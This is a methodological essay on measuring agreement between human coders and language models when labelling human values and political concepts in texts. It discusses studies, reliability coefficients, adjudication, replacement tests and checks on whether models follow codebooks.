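In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had ordinary Americans, instead of experts, rate the values in posts from the feeds of 281 X users. GPT-4o first removed posts that were incomprehensible or unsuitable for the workplace, and roughly rated the rest for each of the 19 values so that the researchers could include enough posts expressing the rare ones. Then 1,079 people rated 30 posts each, covering 5,211 posts with a median of six raters per post.

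The raters practised on four posts with obvious values, then took a test of four more and needed two right answers to pass. For each real post, they first identified the broad groups of values it expressed, then considered the specific values within those groups only. They rated each value from 0 to 6. For each post, the researchers then calculated the rank correlation between two raters' orderings of the 19 values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

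| What the researchers compared with one person's ratings | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without adaptation | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on averaged ratings | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model adapted to that person | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues call this measure extremely conservative. Most ratings are 0, so the order of the values depends on a few small ratings. Suppose one rater gives a post 1 for caring, another gives it 1 for tolerance, and both rate everything else 0. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is slightly negative. If both rate everything 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the pair drops out of the calculation. The figures are therefore better for comparing coders than for judging how good any of them is.

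That defence is only partly convincing, though. Artstein and Poesio would say that the two raters in the example deserve their low score because they found none of the same values. Epstein and colleagues also report agreement on the original scale, where one person's rating was on average 1.11 points from the mean of the other raters. For most values the average rating was itself below 1, so this agreement is weaker than it would seem on a scale up to 6.

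People disagreed most about caring, humility and dependability. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for others and not tradition, but they were divided on humility. Some took it as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from appearances. GPT-4o seems to have used yet another meaning of humility. For each of the other 18 values, people gave higher ratings to posts that the model had picked out for that value, but for humility there was no clear difference.

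People agreed more with the fine-tuned model than with one another, but a model can achieve this without special insight by giving the most common reading. In another post, an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw caring and dependability in it, and another saw achievement ("It is about his success"). If 70% of people see mainly caring and 30% mainly achievement, two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that always answers "caring" will agree with 70% of people. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on the averaged ratings of 600 posts with especially high agreement, which is a good way to train it to give the most common reading. The model matched individuals about as well as the average of eight or more other people did.

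### Experts, crowd workers and the design of the task

The Commission's experts and the American raters differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how expertise affects agreement. In *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media*, Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya (2023) gave experts and paid crowd workers the same guide and asked only whether a post expressed any value at all. Alpha was 0.54 among the experts and 0.44 among the crowd workers.

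A gain of 0.10 is small for the extra cost, but the experts also found values in posts about politics, parental pride or the enjoyment of life, where the crowd workers tended to find none. Hiring more crowd workers wouldn't have solved this, because they would presumably have missed the same values. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite the study to justify hiring experts, mainly because experts keep closer to Schwartz's theory. That is a good reason if the aim is to apply the theory, but a weaker one if it is to find out which values the public sees in a text.

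What coders are asked to do can affect their agreement more than their expertise does. *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) is a later study of posts from the same network, VKontakte. The researchers had three experts judge one value at a time, with 200 posts for each value, expecting this to make the task easier. Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to kappa for three or more coders, averaged only 0.30 and was 0.09 for conformity. Three other experts then coded 1,000 posts and could give each post several values, and their overall kappa was 0.60.

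The improvement is smaller than the 0.60 suggests, because that figure apparently pools all the decisions. The average over the ten values is 0.49. Still, kappa rose for nine of the ten, and for benevolence it rose from 0.23 to 0.75. Different people coded different posts, so the new task may not explain the whole increase, but it could plausibly have helped. An expert who is asked only whether a post expresses conformity has to decide how weakly a post can express it and still count, whereas an expert who sees the whole list can label the post as security instead.

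The University of Helsinki's project on parliamentary speeches had the lowest agreement. Coders could give each speech up to three of the 67 values. Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches had more than one coder, so agreement was measured on just 40 of the 140 speeches. It was highest for the Finnish speeches, with a weighted kappa just above 0.2. One coder declined to name a value for seven of 20 speeches, though another coder had labelled most of those seven.

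The near-synonyms and missing rules are more convincing causes of the low agreement than the 50,184 possible combinations of values, which Pretnar Žagar partly blames. Chance-corrected coefficients already allow for how rarely coders would match by luck, so the number of combinations can't be the main problem. The coders didn't know, for instance, whether a value counts when the speaker rejects it. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) gave their coders a rule for this: "Even if a sentence violates the value, it still expresses it."

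The Helsinki team then tested GPT models against these labels. Pretnar Žagar reports in *Poking the LLMs* that one model matched the human coder on only eight values across 20 British speeches. The model used just six of the 67 values, most often collaboration and adaptability, which looks like a poor reading of 20 different speeches. But only one person coded the British speeches, and a second person might have agreed with the first little more than the model did.

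### Why coders disagree

Researchers attribute low agreement to poor codebooks and training, ambiguous texts, or legitimate differences between readers. All three probably contribute in every study, but they have different consequences for using human labels as the standard for a model.

The Helsinki results are the clearest case of an unfinished codebook. The VKontakte results also suggest that a better task can raise agreement considerably, and coders on the Greek and French teams reached an alpha above 0.667. However, the Commission's team added rules for a year and alpha hardly changed. When the codebook causes the disagreement, the human labels contain mistakes that better rules would remove, and a model that disagrees with those labels may be applying the definitions more faithfully than the coders did. The remedy is to fix the rules and recode the texts before testing any model.

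Ambiguity is different because training cannot remove it. A text can support two values, as the article about bus drivers does. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each of 1,000 Russian texts for which two language models had already agreed on a label. The two people chose the same value for 624 texts (kappa = 0.58). At least one person chose the models' label for 950 texts, but both did for only 611.

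These figures mean that the two people agreed with each other on a different value from the models' in just 13 texts. Usually one person chose the models' value and the other didn't. A researcher could truthfully report either 95% or 61% support for the models' labels. If such texts really are ambiguous, it's a mistake to count one label as right and the other as wrong. It would be fairer to record what share of readers chose each label, or to accept either one, though accepting any label that one person chose is too lenient because that person may have been careless.

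The third explanation, perspectivism, treats differences between coders as information about the coders. On this view, people bring different experiences to a post and can legitimately see different values in it. Epstein and colleagues found some support for this. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly people held a value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Republicans were also more likely than others to see hedonism, humility and several other values.

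The researchers used such differences to adapt the model to each person. In a pilot study, they identified the posts and values that people disagreed about most and turned them into 25 questions. A statistical model then combined a person's answers with the fine-tuned GPT-4o's ratings to predict how that person would rate new posts. This raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, a smaller gain than the one from fine-tuning on the common reading, which had raised it from 0.165 to 0.294. Part of the further gain may also come from the additional ratings used to train the statistical model rather than from information about the person. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the raters had in common, though 25 questions can reveal only a limited amount about a person.

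The personal values of the Commission's experts were only weakly and unsystematically related to the labels they assigned. Training may have taught the experts to set their own priorities aside, or choosing values researchers may have produced a group whose values varied less to begin with.

Even a strong link wouldn't show that the differences are legitimate, since someone who cares a lot about power and sees it everywhere may be perceptive or may be projecting. Whether the differences are legitimate depends on what the labels are for. Epstein and colleagues want to let people adjust their social media feeds to their own values, so the right label for a post is the one the user would give it, and a model needs labels from the people who will use the feed. Someone who compares party manifestos needs one definition for all parties, which makes the coder's own values a source of error. Researchers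 doing this should check that their results don't change with the choice of coders.

Having the same people code a text more than once could help separate these explanations. If the text is ambiguous, the same person may well choose security in March and universalism in June. If coders disagree because their outlooks differ, each should give the same answer every time. A coder who has misunderstood a rule would also disagree consistently with the others, but that disagreement should disappear once somebody explains the rule.

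### Adjudication

Most projects need a single set of labels, so someone has to settle the disagreements. In the Commission's project, 21 curators did this. They were experienced values researchers and didn't review their own coding. If two coders highlighted the same words and gave them the same labels, the labels stood. If neither marked anything, the text counted as expressing no value. In all other cases, a curator consulted the guide and earlier rulings, then chose a label, changed the highlighted passage or removed the label. The hardest cases went to the project meetings. The group leaders also compared similar passages from different languages that had received different labels.

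This corrects careless errors, makes labels for similar cases more consistent, and gives developers one clear answer per sentence to train a model on. These gains are substantial for a study that needs a common definition.

The published alphas measure how well the coders agreed before curators settled their disagreements. The final labels are probably better, but the alphas can't show by how much. A direct test would be to have two curators settle the same disagreements independently and then compare their decisions. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that curation may favour the curators' own readings. Curation also couldn't help much with the 12% of texts that had only one coder, since there was no second opinion to reveal a problem.

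Adjudication also hides which labels were difficult. In the final dataset, a sentence on which two experts agreed looks the same as one that a curator decided after a long argument. Missing either lowers a model's score equally, although missing the first is much stronger evidence against the model. Majority voting also hides difficulty, because a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Milkova and Rudnev compared their model with majority labels, but they called the experts a benchmark with its own uncertainty and treated the disagreements as possible alternative readings.

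Researchers can exclude hard cases even earlier, when they train coders or models. The Commission's team revised or dropped flashcards when it couldn't agree on an answer, so its coders practised on sentences with an agreed answer. Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on posts with high agreement. Both choices are sensible for teaching, but they give coders and models little practice with texts that people disagree about.

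Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried to predict which arguments coders would disagree about. Training a model to predict disagreement directly worked better than having it predict the values and inferring disagreement from those. Researchers could use such predictions to decide which texts to pay extra people to code. For texts that people have already coded, it is simpler to publish every coder's original label next to the final one. Anyone testing a model can then score it separately on the texts where the coders agreed and on those where they didn't.

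## Models and humans coding the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues had several people and several models code the same texts from the same instructions, for 14 tasks from published political science studies. They used more than one person because judging whether a model codes as well as people do requires knowing how often people disagree with each other.

### Fourteen political science tasks

For each study, the researchers chose one concept and drew 100 random texts from the original collection. The three authors and 13 models then decided whether each text fit the concept. Most of the original studies hadn't published a codebook, so the team wrote new ones from the articles, with GPT-5.5 producing drafts that a person checked. In the core of each codebook, the definition and the rules for "yes", "no" and borderline cases were limited to ten words each.

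| Concept | Texts | Alpha among the three people | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages in an election experiment | 0.869 | 99% |
| Taxes | Survey answers about climate policy | 0.745 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.734 | 88% |
| Finance | Summaries of EU legislation | 0.639 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.460 | 85% |
| Climate security | United Nations speeches | 0.431 | 87% |
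| Gun control | Editorials and readers' letters | 0.411 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | Descriptions of state-media videos | 0.392 | 89% |
| Fund allocation | Indian village assemblies | 0.382 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with US diplomats | 0.372 | 90% |
| Art of rulership | Medieval advice to rulers | 0.363 | 75% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | Cold War advice to US leaders | 0.266 | 64% |
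| Smoking ban enforcement | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.224 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.022 | 53% |

Models agreed more with people on tasks where the people agreed more with one another. In the first seven tasks, alpha among the people averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an average alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the individual coders. In the other seven tasks, the people's average fell to 0.28, and the same 12 models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44. On these harder tasks, the models usually agreed with each person more than the people agreed with one another, as would any coder who reliably gave the most common reading.

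The models also disagreed with people more often on texts that people disagreed about. The researchers set aside one person at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched the person set aside on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of the texts where they didn't. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

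The models also disagreed more on texts that divided people. On the researchers' scale, 0 means that all models gave the same label and 0.5 means an even split. In the more reliable tasks, the average was 0.075 where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they weren't. A vote of 11 models to two would score about 0.26, whereas a vote of two people to one scores 0.44. So even where people were divided, most of the models tended to give the same label. The models may have applied the rule more consistently than the people did, or they may share habits that people lack.

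Specialists also disagreed more often on the texts that divided the models. For two of the tasks, climate security and fiscal policy, the team asked five specialists with doctorates in political science to code 20 texts each. Half were easy texts, on which the models agreed most, and half were hard texts, on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another on 93% of the easy texts and 60% of the hard ones. The three authors had the same agreement rates.

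Paid crowd workers did worse. Each of the 165 workers coded 20 texts from one task, again half easy and half hard. Their average alpha with the authors was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models agreed more closely with the authors in 11 of the 14 tasks. A model is probably the better choice for someone who would otherwise use crowd workers with ten-word rules.

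Nakamura and colleagues call models and people "observationally equivalent" as coders, meaning that their labels show about the same level of agreement and have problems in the same places. The results support this for the coders they tested, but matching those coders is a low standard. Alpha among the people reached 0.667 in only three of the 14 tasks, and content analysts would normally reject the level of reliability that people and models reached in the other 11. The coders had no training and no pilot round, and the researchers say that a trained team would probably have done better. In four tasks, the coders labelled fewer than 14% of the 100 texts "yes", which is too few for a precise alpha.

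Few of the tasks resemble value coding either. All 14 ask a single yes/no question, whereas a value coder usually chooses among ten or more labels, and most ask what a text is about rather than what it expresses. The moral rhetoric task is the most similar to value coding. One manifesto sentence that divided the coders accused a government of turning the health system into a high-wire act from which families might fall. The sentence appeals to care for families but never calls anything right or wrong, and the codebook didn't specify whether such an appeal was enough to count as moral rhetoric. The emotive rhetoric task also concerns what a text expresses, and coders agreed on it no better than chance. Some of the difficult speeches contained only the thanks and compliments that members of parliament routinely exchange.

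The team repeated the exercise with three detailed codebooks written by other researchers. One covers nostalgia in party manifestos, which overlaps with Schwartz's value of tradition, since its examples include sentences about reclaiming a country's heritage. The four original coders had an average alpha of 0.56 with one another. GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with them and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.57. This is better evidence for value coding than most of the 14 main tasks, because it uses a real codebook that the original coders had also used.

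Another codebook sorts violent incidents in Pakistan into 12 categories. Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of 0.67 with the original labels, compared with 0.46 for the three authors, who were doctoral students. The model applied the long instructions better than the students did, unless it had already seen the labels, which is possible because other researchers had reused the dataset.

### What a clearer codebook changed

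If vague rules cause much of the disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on the Cold War texts, where coders had to tell whether an adviser was discussing an adversary's politics or its military. One of the researchers wrote a longer codebook with clearer definitions, rules for passages that mixed the two subjects, and example passages of each kind. The same three people then coded the same 100 texts again. The alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached alphas between 0.54 and 0.64 with them.

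The increase for the people is hard to interpret by itself because they were reading the texts for the second time and one of them had written the new rules. The crowd workers are a cleaner test because the researchers randomly assigned each of them to only one codebook, old or new. Alpha among the workers rose from 0.05 with the old codebook to 0.36 with the new one on the same 20 texts. The new rules themselves therefore probably helped, though only 22 workers took part. The workers' raw agreement with the authors rose less, from 60% to 66%, which could be chance.

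With the new rules, the three coders disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with one another. This suggests that the codebook didn't raise agreement by replacing the concept with something easier to code.

The two weakest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer codebook. Long instructions seem to help only coders who can follow them, so a researcher who improves a codebook for human coders still has to test it on the model. The experiment also covered only one task, which had an unusually poor starting point. The European Commission's value coders had a much longer guide and weekly rulings, but their alpha hardly changed.

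### Two comparisons on values

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) compared how people and a language model applied a codebook derived from Schwartz's theory. The texts were 1,500 short answers in which people in 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. Coders marked whether each answer asked for a value, rejected it, or was mixed or unclear. One researcher and the model each coded all the answers, and a second researcher independently coded a tenth of them.

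On a sample of about 150 answers, the average kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between human and model. On the full set, the kappa between human and model was 0.51. The sample was too small for the difference between 0.49 and 0.55 to show that the model was the better coder.

The first researcher had also seen the model's labels before doing the full coding, and reports becoming more alert to the value "obedient" as a result. This could have raised the first researcher's agreement with the model, but not with the second researcher, who worked blind. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) cites an experiment in which model suggestions changed the labels people assigned and could make the model look more accurate. Comparing the model with the second researcher would avoid this problem.

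Even if coders had agreed perfectly on these labels, answers with the same label could still have expressed different values. Truthfulness was the most popular value, requested in 49% of the answers, but some people wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) needed value labels to reorder people's feeds on X. They gave GPT-4o definitions of the 19 refined values and two coded examples, and had it rate each value in a post from 0 to 6. To test the ratings, they used about 4,500 of the posts that Epstein and colleagues had shown to the American public, each rated by four to ten people. They compared the model's ratings with the average of the human ratings for each post, and each person's ratings with the average of the other raters'.

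| Measure of error | One person | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.74 | 1.45 |

The second measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count for more. GPT-4o did better than people on both measures overall, but people had lower mean absolute error on stimulation, achievement and personal security. They also made fewer large errors on personal security.

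Most ratings in this dataset are 0, so a coder who answered 0 every time would have a low mean absolute error. Such a coder would make a large error on every post with a strong value, and the squared measure penalizes large errors more heavily, so 1.45 against 1.74 is the more useful comparison.

In an experiment with 141 participants, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the ratings to rank each person's own feed by a value important to that person, and showed the top 20 posts next to the ordinary feed. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 100% for preservation of nature but 47% for interpersonal conformity. This tests only the highest-scoring posts, since a model could find 20 clear cases among about 270 posts and still rate the rest poorly.

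### Better than a person, but not than a panel

The comparison between 1.45 and 1.74 suggests that the model is better than a human rater, but that conclusion depends on how averaging affects errors.

Take the correct rating of a post to be the average that a very large number of people would give it. Suppose one person's rating differs from that by a random error with standard deviation s, and that six people rate each post independently. The average of five people still has some error, so a person who is compared with it misses by more than s:

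√(s² + s²/5) ≈ 1.10s

Now take a model whose own error is slightly smaller, 0.9s, and compare it with the average of all six people:

√((0.9s)² + s²/6) ≈ 0.99s

The model does better than the individual rater, scoring 0.99s against 1.10s. A small part of this difference arises because the model is compared with an average of six raters and the individual with an average of five, which is a less steady target. A model exactly as good as one person would therefore score 1.08s and appear slightly better. Most of the difference is real, because the model's own error is 10% smaller than the individual rater's.

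The result doesn't show that the model could replace the panel. The model's error is 0.9s, while the average of two raters has an error of s/√2, or 0.71s, and the average of six has an error of 0.41s.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate GPT-4o's error in the feed study. If the raters' errors were independent, scores of 1.45 and 1.74 would mean that GPT-4o's error was about 0.82 times that of one rater. By this measure, GPT-4o was equivalent to about one and a half raters. That is useful at its price, but three raters per post would give better ratings if a study could afford them.

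An average can also be a rating that nobody would give. Suppose three people see strong benevolence in a post and rate it 4, while three see none and rate it 0. Each person's rating is 2.4 points from the average of the other five. A model that answers 2 matches the average of all six exactly, so it appears far more accurate than any of them, even though none of them shares its reading. When a text supports two readings, a cautious rating in the middle will usually score best in this kind of comparison.

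### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure that compares the model and a human coder with the same group of other human coders. The result is a yes or no on whether the model may replace human coders. The procedure needs at least three human coders and between 50 and 100 texts.

1. Exclude one coder. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining coders who chose the model's label, and the share who chose the excluded coder's label. (For numerical ratings, the distance from the others' ratings takes the place of these shares.)
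2. Count the texts on which the model did at least as well as the excluded coder, and those on which the coder did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, called epsilon, from the coder's percentage, because human labels cost more. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the model's percentage is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this with each coder excluded in turn, and correct the results for the number of tests.
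5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of coders against whom the model succeeded. If it is at least one half, the model passes.

Suppose the excluded coder does better than the model on 16 of 100 texts, the model does better on 12, and they tie on 72. The model is at least as good on 84% of the texts, and the coder on 88%. With an allowance (epsilon) of 0.15, the model passes the test against this coder (p ≈ 0.02), although the coder does better more often. A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than a person. Epsilon determines how much worse, so researchers should choose it before they see the results.

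Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This is encouraging, but it reflects the best result from many attempts, so a researcher who tries many combinations should test the best one again on new texts.

In the basic version of the test, a model can pass without ever detecting a rare value. Imagine three coders who each mark 10 of 100 texts as expressing humility. Any two of them share five marked texts, and all three share three. A model that never finds humility would tie with an excluded coder on 94 texts, lose on the three that everyone marked, and win on the three that only the excluded coder marked. It would pass easily. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and researchers coding values will nearly always need it.

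The test also uses the human coders as its standard, however reliable they are. If they mostly guess, a model that guesses will do as well as they do. A pass means that the model is about as good as another coder of the same kind, which is of little value unless the human alpha is reasonably high.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people coded different texts, as in the study of X posts. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts and a set of human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the model's, and checks whether the mixed group agrees as well as the all-human group. In the humility example, the model that finds nothing would lower alpha from about 0.45 to 0.20, so a version of the test that measures agreement with alpha should detect the problem. About 100 texts were often enough for a decision. On real data, the models passed in about half of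 the cases, and the result depended mainly on the task.

### When models agree with one another

Some researchers use agreement among models, instead of human coders, as the standard. Haman did this in ContentBench, a public benchmark of 1,000 short posts about academic research. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then sorted them into five categories, such as sincere praise and sarcastic criticism, and Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed. Haman also checked every label for obvious mistakes.

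Of 59 cheaper models, the best matched these labels on 97% to nearly 100% of the posts and cost a few dollars per 50,000 posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which many early studies of model coding used, matched about 80% on the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of each category. Older findings that models can't handle tone are therefore a poor guide to newer models. But the benchmark is weak evidence of how models compare with people, because models wrote the texts and chose the labels, and the benchmark excludes any text on which the three models disagreed. Haman describes the scores as agreement with a documented procedure, not as proof that models perform as well as trained coders.

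Agreement among models would be strong evidence that a label is correct if their errors were independent. Suppose five models each label 80% of texts correctly. With independent errors, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time, and a unanimous label would almost never be wrong. If all five make the same errors, they agree on every text but are wrong on one in five.

ContentBench contains examples of errors that many models share. In one post, the writer claims to be thrilled by the robustness of a finding that holds as long as participant 12 stays in the sample. This is plainly mockery, since a result that depends on one person isn't robust, but only 12 of the 59 models classified it correctly. The others labelled it as sincere praise. Only 11 models classified a similar post correctly. A majority vote of all the models would have got both posts wrong, although a vote among only the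 strongest models might not have.

A comparable mistake in value coding might be to label every sarcastic tribute to a politician's success as "achievement". Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't expose this mistake, but adding a few human coders probably would, because people and models are likely to make different errors.

Disagreement among models is more informative than agreement. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that human coders start with the texts on which models disagree, since the codebook tends to be unclear for those texts. They also use the disagreement to calculate a range for a study's results instead of a single figure. Checking disagreements is a good way to find ambiguous texts, but it misses every text that the models misread in the same way, so people still need to code a random sample.

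### Whether human labels should take precedence

Nakamura and colleagues argue that a person's label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when a model's label differs. Their best evidence is that people, including specialists, disagree about the same texts that models disagree about. Replacing individual people's labels with their majority vote also raised alpha between models and people by 0.08, about as much as the 0.07 gained by doing the same for models. If only the models' labels had been erratic, combining the human labels should have made little difference.

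*AI and Research Methods*, a survey of language models in political science, describes human coding as a less secure standard now that models match or exceed people on some tasks, which makes construct validity and robustness more important. Bisbee and Spirling address the same problem in a 2026 working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*. Nakamura and colleagues cite that paper among works that question whether human labels are free of error, and also for its methods of checking how much non-random errors could change a study's results.

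Researchers who give up the human standard still need another one. In *No Big Deal*, slides from an earlier project, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) counted four new versions of ChatGPT in about eight months and noted that using the latest models conflicts with making research replicable. If the newest model became the standard, a label could change from correct to incorrect with the next release.

Models also fail on some tasks where people agree. Haman cites a 2026 study of ethnographic texts in which models fell far short of the accuracy needed, even for features that human coders identified consistently, so ambiguity can't explain those errors. If a model applies the label "humility" oddly, it does so across the whole corpus, whereas a person with an odd idea of humility affects only the texts that person codes.

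Whether a model's value label or a human's should take precedence also depends on what the labels are for. If they are meant to record what users see in their own feeds, a model can't be right when most of those users disagree with it. But it may well apply a fixed definition to manifestos better than a tired coder does.

Human labels are most trustworthy where several blind coders agree, as the three coders did on 1,005 of the 1,400 political science texts. A model label that differs from theirs is probably wrong, and anyone defending it should have to justify it from the codebook. On the other 395 texts, where the coders did not all agree, a disagreement between one coder and the model is equally weak evidence against either.

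## Do the labels follow the codebook and the theory behind it?

A model can agree closely with human coders without using the codebook, because most texts get the same label under the codebook's definition as under the everyday meaning of the label's name. In Schwartz's theory, for example, benevolence is concern for the welfare of people close to you, and concern for everyone else is universalism. In ordinary English, benevolence includes kindness to strangers. A mother's post about her son counts as benevolence under both meanings, but a post about helping famine victims on another continent counts as benevolence only in the everyday sense. If a test sample has 95 posts like the mother's and five like the one about famine, a model that applies only the everyday meaning can still agree with the coders on 95% of the posts.

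### The definition or the name

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) presents tests of whether models follow a codebook's definitions. In its example, one American project counts rallies in support of a person as protests, while another coding scheme excludes them. A model that applies the meaning of "protest" it learned in training, instead of the codebook's definition, will give both projects the same labels, so at least one of them will get wrong data.

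Three of their tests use texts that people have already labelled. One replaces the category names with "LABEL_1", "LABEL_2" and so on, so the model can rely only on the definitions. Another shuffles the names, so each appears with another category's definition. In a value codebook, the definition of security might appear under the name "stimulation", and a model that follows the codebook should then label a post about burglar alarms "stimulation". The third adds a rule that a category doesn't apply to documents that mention an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should change its label only when both the rule and the sentence are present.

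Halterman and Keith ran these tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a codebook for violent incidents in Pakistan. Both models did worse with uninformative or shuffled names, and both did poorly on the elephant test. Mistral did best with the full codebook, but it did better with names alone than with names and definitions. It also put a manifesto sentence about education funding under welfare, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category.

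Training on about 21,000 human-coded incidents raised Mistral's F1 from 0.53 to 0.82. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the model found) into a score between 0 and 1. On a manifesto codebook with 142 categories, training raised F1 only from 0.15 to 0.38. A model trained this way learns whatever the coders did, including any habits that depart from the codebook, so the higher score shows that it imitates the coders better.

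These were small models, and Halterman and Keith expected newer ones to overtake their results. Claude Opus 4.6 has since agreed with the original labels for the Pakistani incidents more closely than Nakamura and colleagues did themselves. But we can't tell from agreement alone whether a model used the definitions, so the tests are worth repeating on each new model. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which researchers paired three label names with three definitions in all six possible ways. How closely the model followed the definitions varied considerably.

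Long codebooks can also skew which values a model chooses. Schwartz's definitions take up about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *EAVIT* that GPT models given all of them tended to choose values from the beginning and end of the list. In the customary order, that would favour self-direction and universalism. They had a smaller model, trained on human-labelled arguments, settle the clear cases first, so GPT-4o needed the definitions of only about three uncertain values per text instead of all 20 in the dataset. F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.69, but the shorter prompt can't account for all of that gain, because the small model scored 0.57 by itself.

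Halterman and Keith also offer checks that require no human labels, and a model that fails them isn't worth testing further. A researcher can paste a definition from the codebook into the prompt as if it were a text to label and see whether the model names the right category, or reorder the categories and see whether the labels change.

### Revising the prompt and freezing it

Improving the prompt doesn't reliably make a model follow a definition it has ignored, though it helped most models on the Cold War texts. Researchers at Caltech found that improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors models had made with a basic prompt, and that errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. This figure may overstate the benefit, because it doesn't count correct labels that a new prompt might make wrong.

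Repeatedly revising the prompt also makes the test less trustworthy. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on the same 200 texts, and all 20 would label 70% of texts correctly in the long run. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 76% by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the researcher can't tell how much of an improvement is real.

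*Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) recommends the standard machine-learning remedy of dividing the human-coded texts into three parts. The researcher takes examples for the prompt from one part and compares versions of the prompt on another. The researcher then freezes everything, including the model and its settings, and tests the final version once on the third, unused part.

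The last step exposes rules that work only for the texts that prompted them. After reading the model's errors, a researcher might add the rule that complaints about crime express security under threat, which should help with new texts. A rule that articles about school buses express universalism would fix one error and probably cause others. Human coders must also receive any new rule and recode the test texts, or they and the model will use different codebooks. Researchers who give the model the human coders' exact codebook and never revise it can skip the middle part.

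Following their own advice, McLaren and colleagues froze the instructions and tested common prompting tips on four political science tasks, using six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The tips were to include labelled examples, tell the model that it is an expert, and have it reason step by step. The effects went in both directions, and some were very large.

| Change to the prompt | Model and task | F1 before | F1 after |
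|---|---|---|---|
| Add examples | DeepSeek R1, whether climate impacts seem near or distant | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Assign an expert role | Llama 3.1, same task | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1, same task | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1, tone of economic news | 0.71 | 0.47 |

These are among the most extreme cases. Averaged over the four tasks, most changes were small, and some of those may be due to chance because the models ran at settings that let their answers vary. The two models that did best without examples, GPT OSS and Qwen 3, did slightly worse with them. A different model did best on each task, so McLaren and colleagues suggest that researchers first choose a model by comparing several on their own texts, then try adding examples, and experiment with roles and reasoning only if the results are still poor.

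None of the four tasks involved coding values, but there is little reason to expect values to be easier. Pretnar Žagar also reports that the prompt had a big effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o coded values in parliamentary speeches, and that the models did best in the language the speaker used.

### What models count as a value

Some prompt revision is clearly useful when researchers study the errors first. In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) used language models to label non-English posts with Schwartz's values. They compared several models, prompts and languages of instruction, and found that the models differed in which values they assigned to the posts. They then repeatedly analysed the errors and revised the prompt, which reduced the number of values assigned without good reason and brought the labels closer to those of experts.

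Milkova and Rudnev used recurring errors to write rules for which posts to send to an expert. This is a sensible use of the expert's time, but such rules can only catch kinds of error that somebody has already noticed, so a random sample of the remaining posts would still need checking.

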